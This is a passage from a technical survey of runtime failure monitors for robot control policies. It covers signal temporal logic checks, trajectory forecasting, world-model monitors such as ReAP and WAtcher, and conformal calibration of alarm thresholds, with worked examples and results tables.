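SMARLA was tested on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The results above for STAC, FIPER, SAFE and Progress Probes come from policies trained on demonstrations, and tests on robot policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning are hard to find. FIPER lists reinforcement learning as future work. Sa and colleagues come closest to such a test, because they used their value estimates to weight the data in a further round of training. The sandwich robot's completion rate rose from 70 to 85 per cent, but with 20 trials the difference could be chance, and this rate measures the policy's improvement rather than the monitor's accuracy.

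Any further training changes a policy's weights, and therefore the activations that a monitor has been trained to use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that keeps learning after each run. On 434 recorded runs of real robots, it ranked failures better than a fixed monitor after an unannounced change of task or policy version. Before any change, it did worse, with an average score of 0.56 compared with 0.62 for the fixed monitor and 0.68 for SAFE-MLP. It also requires the outcome of every run, which can't be observed if an alarm stops the run.

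Some of these signals cannot be used on a controller like the cart-pole DQN. A DQN chooses one push at a time, so STAC has no overlapping plans to compare. It also always chooses the same push in the same state, so the entropy of its actions is zero. Progress Probes need a task that finishes, and balancing a pole has no end point. SAFE's method could work on a DQN's activations, but it would need failed runs to learn from, as SMARLA does.

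## Monitors that predict what will happen next

Most of the monitors described so far learn the signs of trouble from recorded runs. Others check a rule that an engineer has written, and they can warn earlier if they also forecast the rest of the run.

### Checking a written rule

Engineers often write such rules in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number. Operators such as *globally* (at every moment of a period) and *eventually* (at least once in the period) specify when a statement has to hold. If $p$ is the cart's position and the square stands for "globally", the rule that the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre for 500 steps is

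$$\varphi = \square_{[0,500]}\,\big(2.4 - |p| > 0\big)$$

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) uses a score called *robustness*, which is positive if a run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it, and whose size shows by how much. At a single moment, the robustness of $2.4 - |p| > 0$ is $2.4 - |p|$. The robustness of a "globally" rule is the lowest value over the period, and that of an "eventually" rule is the highest.

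Suppose the cart's positions in a short run are 0, 0.6, 1.5, 1.9 and 1.2. The distances left to the edge are 2.4, 1.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2, so the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.5. The cart could have been almost half a unit further out at every step without leaving the track.

During a run, most of the period still lies ahead, so Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval containing every robustness value that the finished run could have. If the five positions above are only the start of a 500-step run, and the position can reach 4.8, the robustness could still fall to −2.4 but can no longer rise above 0.5, so the interval is [−2.4, 0.5]. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls the verdict at this point "unknown". The verdict becomes "violated" when the upper end of the interval drops below zero and "satisfied" when the lower end rises above zero.

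These checks are fast. The software library MSTLO, from a paper of the same name (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), took about 0.3 microseconds per reading for a rule with one time operator inside another, and 469 microseconds when it computed the interval. Early verdicts also let testers stop a simulation once the verdict is settled, which saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time in most of Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments.

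For the cart, however, the upper end drops below zero only when the cart has left the track, and the lower end stays at −2.4 until the run is over. A stricter rule can help. Thomsen and colleagues give the example of a temperature that must return below 90 degrees within five minutes whenever it exceeds 100. A similar rule for the cart might be that whenever it is more than 2 units from the center, it must return to within 1.5 units in the next 50 steps. The cart can break this rule while still on the track.

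An alarm based only on the distance to the edge can't distinguish a cart racing outwards from one rolling back, since both have 0.4 units left when they are 2 units from the centre. To tell them apart, the monitor has to predict where the cart will go.

### Forecasts from known physics or past states

If engineers have accurate equations for the system, the monitor can copy the current state into a simulator, let the policy control the simulated cart for the next 50 steps, and compute the robustness of the past and predicted steps together. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) applies model-based prediction to STL rules. Because the simulation can include the policy, it can reveal a drift the policy is about to cause. The prediction will be wrong if the real motor has weakened, and a policy that works from camera images would also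 need simulated images.

When the equations are unknown, the monitor can extend the recent trend. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do this with a Taylor polynomial, which describes a curve by its current value, its slope, the change in its slope and so on. Their monitor, TPM, estimates these from the last few states. With three states, let $\Delta_1$ be the latest change and $\Delta_2$ the difference between the latest change and the one before. The forecast $m$ steps ahead is

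$$\hat{x}_m = x_0 + m\,\Delta_1 + \frac{m^2}{2}\,\Delta_2$$

Suppose the cart's last three recorded positions are 1.50, 1.58 and 1.68. Then $\Delta_1 = 0.10$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.02$, and the forecast for five steps ahead is $1.68 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 2.43$, just off the track. Time-to-collision (TTC), a standard measure in driving research, assumes constant velocity, so it would predict 2.18 and give no warning.

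Henzinger and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the forecast's error, which grows with the time between readings and with how far ahead the forecast reaches. Computing the bound requires limits on how sharply the system can change during the predicted period, which past states alone don't provide. The bound also assumes smooth motion. A cart-pole controller switches between full force left and full force right, so the acceleration jumps. TPM can still make a forecast in this case, but the bound doesn't apply.

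The main test used a simulated racing car that had to stay at least half a metre from the track's edges. All 70 controllers were hand-designed and used no neural networks. Some followed a planned path, and others steered towards the widest gap. The percentages in the table are shares of time steps, not of runs.

| Controller | Look-ahead | TPM: danger detected | TPM: false warnings | TTC: danger detected | TTC: false warnings |
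|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 1.4% | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gap-seeking | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 5.4% | 80.8% | 1.8% |
| Path-following | 1 s | 99.1% | 9.9% | 87.0% | 23.6% |
| Gap-seeking | 1 s | 99.7% | 26.2% | 91.1% | 19.8% |

TPM detected more of the danger than TTC in every row, but on the gap-seeking controllers, which drive less smoothly, it raised more false warnings too. The car's state updates 100 times per second, so a rate of 5.4 per cent means about five false warnings per second of safe driving. To use these warnings, an operator would have to combine successive ones into a single alarm. When TPM predicted twice as far ahead, it raised five to seven times as many false warnings.

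### Imagined futures and safety values

Robots that work from camera images need another kind of forecast, because there are no simple equations for what the camera will show. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of actions. It usually compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that list. It can predict many steps ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next. Several monitors from 2026 use world models. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one of them, Check-VLA, compares the policy's planned movements with the predictions of a separate world model.

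*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can accumulate over an imagined run, and that a program searching for the best action tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A monitor that scores only the policy's proposed action avoids this selection effect, but its errors can still accumulate.

A forecast also needs a score. For the cart, a natural one is the smallest distance to the edge in the predicted future, but this depends on what the controller does next. A *safety value function* assumes that the safest possible controller takes over immediately. If $l(s)$ is a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, the value is the worst margin that this controller would have to accept:

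$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, l(s_t)$$

A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Suppose the cart is 2 units out and moving outwards, so its margin is 0.4. Each push changes its speed by about 0.2 units per second, so with 50 pushes per second the cart can brake at about 10 units per second squared. If we ignore the pole, a cart moving at 2 units per second needs 0.2 units to stop, which gives a value of 0.2. At 3 units per second, with the same margin, it needs 0.45 units, so the value is −0.05 and the cart cannot stop in time.

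The value also satisfies a step-by-step equation, in which $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$:

$$V(s) = \min\Big(l(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

A network can learn $V$ from this equation by reinforcement learning on runs generated by a world model. A classifier trained on observations labelled safe or unsafe then provides the margin $l$ (Cao and Bansal, *When World Models Lie*, 2026). Networks that learn values like $V$ are called *safety critics*. The critic in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) scores a proposed action instead of a state, and users can describe the danger in words. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts only whether the system will stay safe for a fixed number of steps.

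Waiting for $V$ to turn negative would give little early warning. A cart drifting outwards at 1 unit per second can stop within 0.05 units, so $V$ stays positive until two or three steps before the edge. SMARLA raised its cart-pole alarms about 100 steps ahead because it predicts what the current policy will do. The safety value is more useful when a capable fallback controller is ready, since it shows how long the system can wait before handing over control.

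### ReAP

*ReAP*, from October 2026, presents a monitor of the same name that evaluates both the present and the predicted future. Its detector uses only the current camera images. A pretrained vision network extracts features from them, and a smaller network compresses the features into a latent state and computes a risk between 0 and 1.

The detector learns from runs labeled only as successes or failures. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run, it rises steadily from 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last, because the early frames often look normal.

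The predictor takes the detector's latent state and the policy's planned movements, usually the next ten. It predicts the latent state after the robot makes these movements. The last part of the detector, which stays fixed, then turns this prediction into a second risk. For example, a gripper may be in a reasonable position, but its planned movement would knock over a cup. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk reaches its threshold.

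*ReAP* mainly compares monitors by *balanced time-weighted accuracy*, or bTWA:

$$\text{bTWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{detected}}\Big(1 - \frac{t_i}{T_i}\Big) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the step of the first alarm in a failed run of length $T_i$, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful runs without an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches eight of ten failures, each halfway through the run, and raises false alarms on two of ten successes. The first term is 0.4 and the second is 0.8, so the monitor's bTWA is 0.6, whereas its balanced accuracy is 0.8. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or if it raises one at the first step of every run.

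The metric measures how early in the run an alarm comes, rather than its lead time before the failure. If a robot drops a plate at step 450 of a 500-step run, an alarm at step 400 leaves 50 steps to react but scores only 0.2 out of 1.

The table shows bTWA for four simulated settings and three tasks on a real two-armed robot running π0.5. All the policies learned from demonstrations. Fast-WAM is a *world-action model*, a policy that learns to predict video as well as actions. RND is the unfamiliarity check that FIPER also uses, LogpZO is the score that FAIL-Detect uses, and ACCEL measures uncertainty in how the policy generates its actions.

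| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | Real: cloth | Real: plates | Real: cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.487 | 0.542 | 0.599 | 0.518 |
| ACCEL | – | 0.628 | 0.512 | 0.491 | 0.584 | 0.407 | 0.452 |
| RND | 0.584 | 0.751 | 0.667 | 0.537 | 0.566 | 0.597 | 0.608 |
| LogpZO | 0.475 | 0.714 | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.541 | 0.754 | 0.547 |
| FIPER | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.645 | 0.541 | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
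| SAFE-MLP | 0.622 | 0.758 | 0.589 | 0.551 | 0.624 | 0.801 | 0.572 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.502 | 0.724 | 0.562 | 0.578 | – | – | – |
| ReAP | 0.701 | 0.780 | 0.701 | 0.651 | 0.603 | 0.818 | 0.718 |

ReAP had the highest score in every setting except the real-robot cloth task. In simulation, its advantage came largely from earlier alarms. Another monitor had a higher balanced accuracy in three of the four simulated settings. On OpenVLA, for example, FIPER's was 0.808 and ReAP's was 0.770. On the real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.713 on cloth, 0.900 on plates and 0.800 on cubes. Each real task had only 40 test runs, and about ten of the plate runs failed, so the small difference between ReAP and SAFE-MLP on plates could easily be chance.

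The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and doesn't have to wait for the policy. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 needs to plan. SAFE-MLP adds no measurable time, while LogpZO, RND and ACCEL add 10 to 21 milliseconds. In the real-robot tests, the system recorded ReAP's alarms but didn't act on them, so the results don't show whether the alarms would have prevented any failures.

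The forecast contributes less than one might expect from ReAP's design. In the simulated settings, the detector alone scored between 0.626 and 0.750, and the predictor alone scored only 0.005 to 0.014 higher. Using both added another 0.006 to 0.025. Forecasting further ahead also made little difference. On π0, the predictor scored 0.745 at one step ahead, 0.755 at ten and 0.736 at thirty.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the predictor works partly as a second failure classifier that also takes the planned action as input. When trained only to predict the future latent state, it scored 0.493, no better than a monitor that never raises an alarm. It scored 0.642 when trained only to predict the future risk, and 0.683 with both objectives. The planned action did matter, because replacing it with an action from another run of the same task cut the score to 0.618, but this increased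 the error in the predicted latent state by only 13 per cent.

ReAP's thresholds may also inflate its scores, because they vary with the share of the run that has passed, which a robot can't know until the run ends. When the thresholds depended on the number of steps instead, the detector's score on OpenVLA fell from 0.671 to 0.535 or lower.

ReAP's alarms seemed to come early enough to be useful. The developers had an AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, mark when each failed run began to go wrong. Among the failures that ReAP caught, its alarms came before this point by an average of 8 per cent of the run's length on OpenVLA and 4.5 per cent on π0. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after it, by an average of 5 per cent of the run's length on OpenVLA and 2 per cent on π0. But on tasks it had not been trained on, ReAP scored only 0.568, about the same as SAFE-LSTM's 0.556.

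### WAtcher

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma et al., 2026) takes the forecast from the policy itself, a world-action model also trained on demonstrations. Before the robot carries out a chunk of 16 commands, the video part of the policy generates low-resolution images of the likely result. Safe-Guard, a small separate network, receives these images, the current views, the robot's state and the commands. It estimates a risk for each command and for the whole chunk, and uses the highest estimate. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats and plans again.

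Safe-Guard learns from physical events, whereas ReAP learns from whether the task succeeded. Shan and colleagues altered the movements of expert demonstrations, for example by lowering a gripper into the table, and recorded what happened. They collected 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. An example counts as hazardous if the robot hits something it shouldn't, drops an object, makes a faulty movement such as exceeding its motion limits, or touches a hand with a knife. A robot can fail its task without any of these events, so WAtcher is closer than ReAP to a safety monitor in the sense of the opening section.

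On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 92.1 per cent, compared with 81.8 for a monitor modelled on SAFE and 87.9 for one modelled on ContactGuard. ContactGuard uses a separate world model to predict the visual result of a planned chunk, then checks that prediction for signs of failure. All three monitors did much worse on tasks absent from the training data. Safe-Guard reached 75.9 per cent, the SAFE-based monitor 66.4 and the ContactGuard-based monitor 70.8. General AI models did poorly without task-specific training. On a separate set of 300 questions, GPT-6-Astra reached 72.5 per cent and Safe-Guard 94.2.

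Unlike ReAP, Safe-Guard acted on its alarms in these tests. The table shows how often a hazard occurred in 400 simulated runs on four familiar tasks and in 60 real runs set up to be dangerous.

| Check before each chunk | Simulated runs with a hazard | Real runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 43 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard without imagined images | 16.8% | 13 of 60 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 15.3% | 11 of 60 |
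| Safe-Guard | 10.8% | 6 of 60 |

In simulation, well over half of the reduction came without imagined images. The images helped most with dropped objects, because the commands alone often don't reveal a slip. A conventional check that calculated collisions from the exact positions of all objects cut runs with unwanted contacts from 52 to 11, but runs with dropped objects only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut runs with dropped objects to 25. The collision check forecasts from known physics, but it missed most drops because its equations covered only geometry.

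In a smaller simulated test with randomized scenes, Safe-Guard lowered the hazard rate from 27.5 to 10.0 per cent. Rejecting the same share of chunks at random lowered it only to 25.0 per cent, so most of the reduction came from which chunks Safe-Guard rejected, not how many. The check adds 32 milliseconds to the 92 that the policy needs. Success on five ordinary real-world tasks was 75.5 per cent without Safe-Guard and 74.0 with it.

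### When the forecast is wrong

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models can reproduce a policy's failures. It ran five robot policies in a conventional simulator and again inside seven world models, where each policy acted on images the model generated. Three of the policies were versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

The world models got the frequency of each type of failure wrong by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, while repeating the runs in the simulator gave a difference of only 6 points. The models were also poor at showing where in a task each policy tends to fail. Their correlation with the simulator ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 between two sets of simulator runs.

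The most worrying result for safety is that world models usually underestimated how much a small change to a scene affected a policy's success rate. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all models and pairs, 95.2 per cent of the predictions understated the size of the change.

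Part of the apparent bias towards optimism in that percentage comes from how the pairs were selected. Every pair was chosen for its large difference, so even a guess would usually be too small. The models also often misjudged which scene was harder, which is more telling. For changes in an object's orientation, they correctly identified the harder scene in only 26 to 59 per cent of cases, with ties counted as errors.

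These tests covered whole runs, over which errors can accumulate. ReAP and WAtcher usually predict only ten to sixteen commands ahead, so their forecasts may be more accurate. Even so, a world model that leaves out the effect of a turned bottle could cause a monitor to underestimate the risk of failure in the situations where a warning matters most.

### Correcting the safety value during a run

Cao and Bansal's method, published in September 2026, measures the world model's error while the robot works. At each step, it compares the predicted latent state $\hat{z}_t$ with the latent state $z_t$ inferred from the new observation. It uses the recent errors to set a radius $q$, and then searches for the lowest safety value within this distance of the next predicted state:

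$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

Suppose the safety value is 0.4 at the predicted state and falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. If the model has been accurate and the radius is 0.5, the corrected value is 0.25. If errors grow and the radius rises to 1.5, the corrected value is −0.05, and a safety policy takes over. The target is a radius that covers about 80 per cent of errors. The method widens the radius after errors that exceed it, up to a fixed limit, and shrinks it while predictions are good.

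An unfamiliarity monitor might raise an alarm at any large prediction error. This method can ignore one if all the states nearby are safe.

In the first test, a simulated car drove into a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times faster. The world model had learned from 1,500 runs without such a zone. One rival method, UNISafe, measures disagreement between several predictors, but they all made similar errors and the car crashed. Another, ACoFi, checks whether the safety value is consistent with its own training target. It also missed the change, because the value and the target came from the same faulty model. Cao and Bansal's method detected the larger prediction error and steered the car away from the obstacle.

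They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the arm's main policy on 600 recorded runs, and the safety value and safety policy by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary conditions, the new method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. When they delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new method but often stopped the arm from finishing, and the new method had the highest success rate.

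In the hardware test's 480 runs, a robot arm replayed recorded movements for tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under normal conditions, all the methods rescued many recordings that would otherwise have failed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other methods rescued half as many as the new one. The new method's correction took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others.

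Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is weak with the settings used on hardware. For a run of 100 steps, it guarantees only a 75 per cent or greater probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 62 per cent of steps. It also assumes that the new run resembles the runs used to set the limit on the radius, which may not be true once the safety policy starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The slippery car had to travel further than predicted before the method could respond, so a sudden change close to an obstacle could leave too little time to avoid it.

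## Choosing when to raise the alarm

All the monitors described so far produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Suppose the risk score in a failing run climbs steadily from 0 to 1, and the failure comes at step 200. A threshold of 0.5 gives 100 steps of warning, and a threshold of 0.8 gives only 40. But scores also rise in successful runs. If three successful runs in ten pass 0.5 and only one passes 0.8, the lower threshold gives 60 more steps of warning but also two more false alarms in every ten successful runs. SMARLA's three alarm rules involved the same trade-off.

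Bhardwaj and colleagues choose when to raise the alarm by minimising the false alarm rate plus $\lambda$ times the average time at which the monitor detects a failure. With a larger $\lambda$, the operator accepts more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings. The average covers only detected failures, so a missed failure adds nothing to the sum. An operator who used this formula alone could end up with a monitor that catches a few failures early and misses the rest.

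### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. In 100,000 runs there will be about 100 failures, and the monitor will catch 95 of them. It will also raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 successful runs. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

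$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Detecting every failure would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. Even 9 per cent may be enough. If every correct alarm prevents a failure, the monitor is worth having as long as a failure does more harm than about 10.5 needless stops.

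*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to tell operators how far they can trust an alarm. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, reads the activations of policies trained on demonstrations. The paper calculates that at least 71 per cent of alarms are right, given a detection rate of at least 35 per cent and a false alarm rate of at most 20 per cent. That figure is high mainly because the policy failed in 58 per cent of its runs. If it failed once in 1,000 runs, the same two rates would guarantee only that at least 0.2 per cent of alarms are right.

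### One step and a whole run

A false alarm rate for a single step can look much better than it is. If each step of a successful run has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

To keep the chance of a false alarm during the whole run at 5 per cent, the chance at each step would have to be about 0.026 per cent. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so false alarms tend to cluster, and fewer runs have one than if the steps were independent. The rate per step alone is not enough to calculate how many runs will have one.

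*ReAP* compared the two ways of setting thresholds, using its detector on runs of the OpenVLA policy. Thresholds set separately for each moment gave a balanced accuracy of 0.618, and thresholds set for the whole run gave 0.744. But the separate thresholds raised alarms earlier, after 15 per cent of the run on average instead of 45 per cent, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also reports more warnings and more false alarms when its monitor treats each step separately.

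### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can limit the false alarm rate for whole runs without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. The operator collects $n$ successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these $n$ numbers from smallest to largest. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the number at rank

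$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 5 per cent, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 highest scores. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds it.

The method guarantees that a new successful run has at most a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm at any step. This guarantee requires the 99 runs and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement.

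To prove this, we rank the highest scores of all 100 runs from lowest to highest. Because the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to hold any rank. It triggers an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, which means at least 95 of the other scores are lower and it ranks 96th or higher. Only five of the 100 ranks qualify, so the probability of an alarm is at most 5 per cent. For any $n$, the same argument gives a bound of $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is never more than $\alpha$. Ties can only make an alarm less likely.

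The argument works for any score, including a poor one. Agia uses it to limit STAC's false alarms over a whole run.

Small samples can make a low target unreachable. With 12 successful runs and a target of 5 per cent, the formula gives rank 13, which doesn't exist. Using the highest of the 12 scores as the threshold guarantees only 1/13, or 7.7 per cent. A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 successful runs, and a 1 per cent target needs 99. Some monitors leave out the "+1" and use an ordinary percentile of the scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and treats its error level as approximate, and *ReAP* claims no guarantee for small samples.

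Combining monitors also weakens the guarantee. If either of two parts can trigger the alarm, as in *ReAP*, and each has a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the combined rate could reach $2\alpha$. In one test of *ReAP* on OpenVLA, with a target false alarm rate of 15 per cent for each part, the detector raised false alarms on 14 of 75 successful runs and the predictor on 13. Together they raised false alarms on 21, or 28 per cent.

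### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration on successful runs does not guarantee that the monitor detects any failures. A monitor that scored each run with one random number would meet the 5 per cent limit on false alarms but catch only about 5 per cent of failures.

The limit on false alarms applies to the average over all runs, so the rate in some situations can be much higher. A monitor with an overall false alarm rate of 5 per cent could have a rate of 1 per cent in nine tenths of runs and 41 per cent in the rest. If those remaining runs involve a heavy load or poor light, operators who work under those conditions will have good reason to distrust the monitor.

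The limit also applies only to the average false alarm rate across all the sets of calibration runs an operator might have collected. With 99 runs and a 5 per cent target, the actual rate will lie between about 2 and 9 per cent for nine in ten such sets. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise the highest-score method because it met its target in only 57 to 71 per cent of their experiments on known tasks. But its average false alarm rate was close to the target, for example 19.2 per cent for a target of 20, which is all the guarantee requires.

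Finally, the guarantee lapses when conditions change, because new runs are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, a changed environment and changes in operators' behaviour as possible causes. A new task has the same effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes exchangeability as approximate on new tasks, but considers the thresholds transferable because successful runs had similar scores on old and new tasks. VLA-TuG's scores transferred less well. With a target false alarm rate of 20 per cent, its actual rate rose from 19 per cent on known tasks to 37 per cent on new ones.

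### Calibrating on failures

An operator can limit missed failures by applying the same method to failing runs. The operator takes the highest score before the failure from each of 99 failing runs and sets the threshold at the fifth smallest of these scores. When ranked with these 99, the highest pre-failure score from a new failing run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance that it stays below the threshold is at most 5 per cent. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a similar calibration to limit how often a monitor fails to detect a situation named in a written rule.

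Collecting enough failures is difficult. A 5 per cent limit on missed failures requires data from at least 19 failures, and the simulated humanoid would need about 2 million episodes to fall that many times. New failures must also be exchangeable with the old ones, so the limit doesn't cover kinds of failure that have never occurred.

The two limits can also conflict. For example, calibration on successful runs might require a threshold of at least 0.7, while calibration on failing runs might require one of at most 0.5. No threshold then meets both targets, so the operator needs a better score or looser targets.

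VLA-TuG uses a procedure called *Learn-then-Test* to check both targets together. For each of 181 possible thresholds, it counts the false alarms on successful runs and the failures without a timely alarm. It accepts a threshold only if these counts would be very unlikely for a monitor that missed either target. With at least 90 per cent probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets. If it accepts none, the operator learns before deployment that the monitor can't deliver the requested rates.

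Podolinsky and colleagues tested this method in 14 simulated experiments, each with 66 to 90 successful and 92 to 120 failing runs for calibration. The table compares it with the highest-score method. "Early" is the share of failures in which the alarm came by the time the mistake became apparent.

| Method | False alarm target | Known tasks: false alarms | Known tasks: early | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: early |
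|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Highest score | 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Highest score | 30% | 28.6% | 83.1% | 56.9% | 77.3% |
| Both targets | 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Both targets | 30% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Both targets | 50% | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

With a false alarm target of 20 per cent, the procedure could guarantee early detection of only 35 per cent of failures, and it found an acceptable threshold in seven of the 14 experiments. With a target of 10 per cent, it found no acceptable threshold in any experiment. To pass the test for the 10 per cent target, a threshold could produce no false alarms in 66 successful runs, or at most one in 90.

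On known tasks, both targets held in every experiment in which the joint method accepted a threshold. On new tasks, the false alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of those experiments, compared with at most 21 per cent for the highest-score method at the same targets, all 15 per cent or more. Much of this advantage seems to come from the joint method being more conservative, since on new tasks the highest-score method with a target of 10 per cent performed almost exactly like the joint method with a target of 20. An operator who expects conditions to change could get a similar result from the highest-score method by choosing a stricter target, but without the guarantee on detection.

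### Thresholds that change during a task

A robot's score may normally be higher while it grips an object than while it moves its arm through empty space. A constant threshold has to allow for the highest normal score, so it may miss an abnormal score when scores are normally lower. FAIL-Detect, the monitor from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore uses a threshold that changes with time.

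It divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group provides the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$, which can be larger where normal scores vary more. For each run $j$ in the second group, FAIL-Detect finds the largest deviation above the average, measured in widths:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

It then takes a high percentile $h$ of these deviations and sets the threshold at $\mu_t + h\,w_t$. Suppose the average score is 1 in free movement and 4 during a grip, with widths of 0.5 and 1. If $h$ is 2, the thresholds are 2 and 6. A score of 3 in free movement triggers an alarm, whereas a constant threshold of 6 would miss it. Each run contributes one number, its largest deviation, so the conformal proof still applies if $h$ is the value at rank $k$.

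FAIL-Detect's own score, LogpZO, measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into standard random noise, and an unfamiliar observation tends to produce unusually large noise. The tests used policies trained on demonstrations for four simulated tasks and two tasks on a real two-armed robot. Choosing the best score for each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the robot. An operator could expect somewhat lower accuracy, because they would have to choose a score in advance.

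To isolate the effect of the threshold, the same paper compared a constant and a time-varying threshold on STAC's score, with and without a camera shift during the run. The time-varying threshold gave earlier alarms in all eight comparisons. When placing a square nut on a peg, for example, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352. Successful runs took about 151 steps, so the constant threshold's alarms mostly came too late to be useful.

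The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The time-varying threshold had higher weighted accuracy in five comparisons and lower in three. On the nut task, weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. But this measure weights the detection rate by the share of runs that succeed, which was about 90 per cent here. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored about 0.90, so the improvement may come partly from raising more alarms.

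A threshold that varies with time must also work for runs of different lengths. *ReAP* estimates how much of a run has passed by dividing the elapsed steps by the average length of successful calibration runs. This estimate doesn't depend on when the current run will end, so the thresholds could work on a real robot.

Varying the threshold during a task doesn't protect against changed conditions. When FAIL-Detect's real robot started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged almost every successful run. These runs were often slow or jerky, which raised their scores. New thresholds based on successes under the changed conditions helped, but the researchers had only 13 or 14 such runs to set $h$, too few to guarantee their 5 per cent target.

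### Adapting after conditions change

An *adaptive threshold* moves during deployment, so the operator doesn't have to stop and recalibrate. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updates its threshold $\tau$ after each successful run:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(A - \alpha)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a target of 10 per cent, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a run without one lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm.

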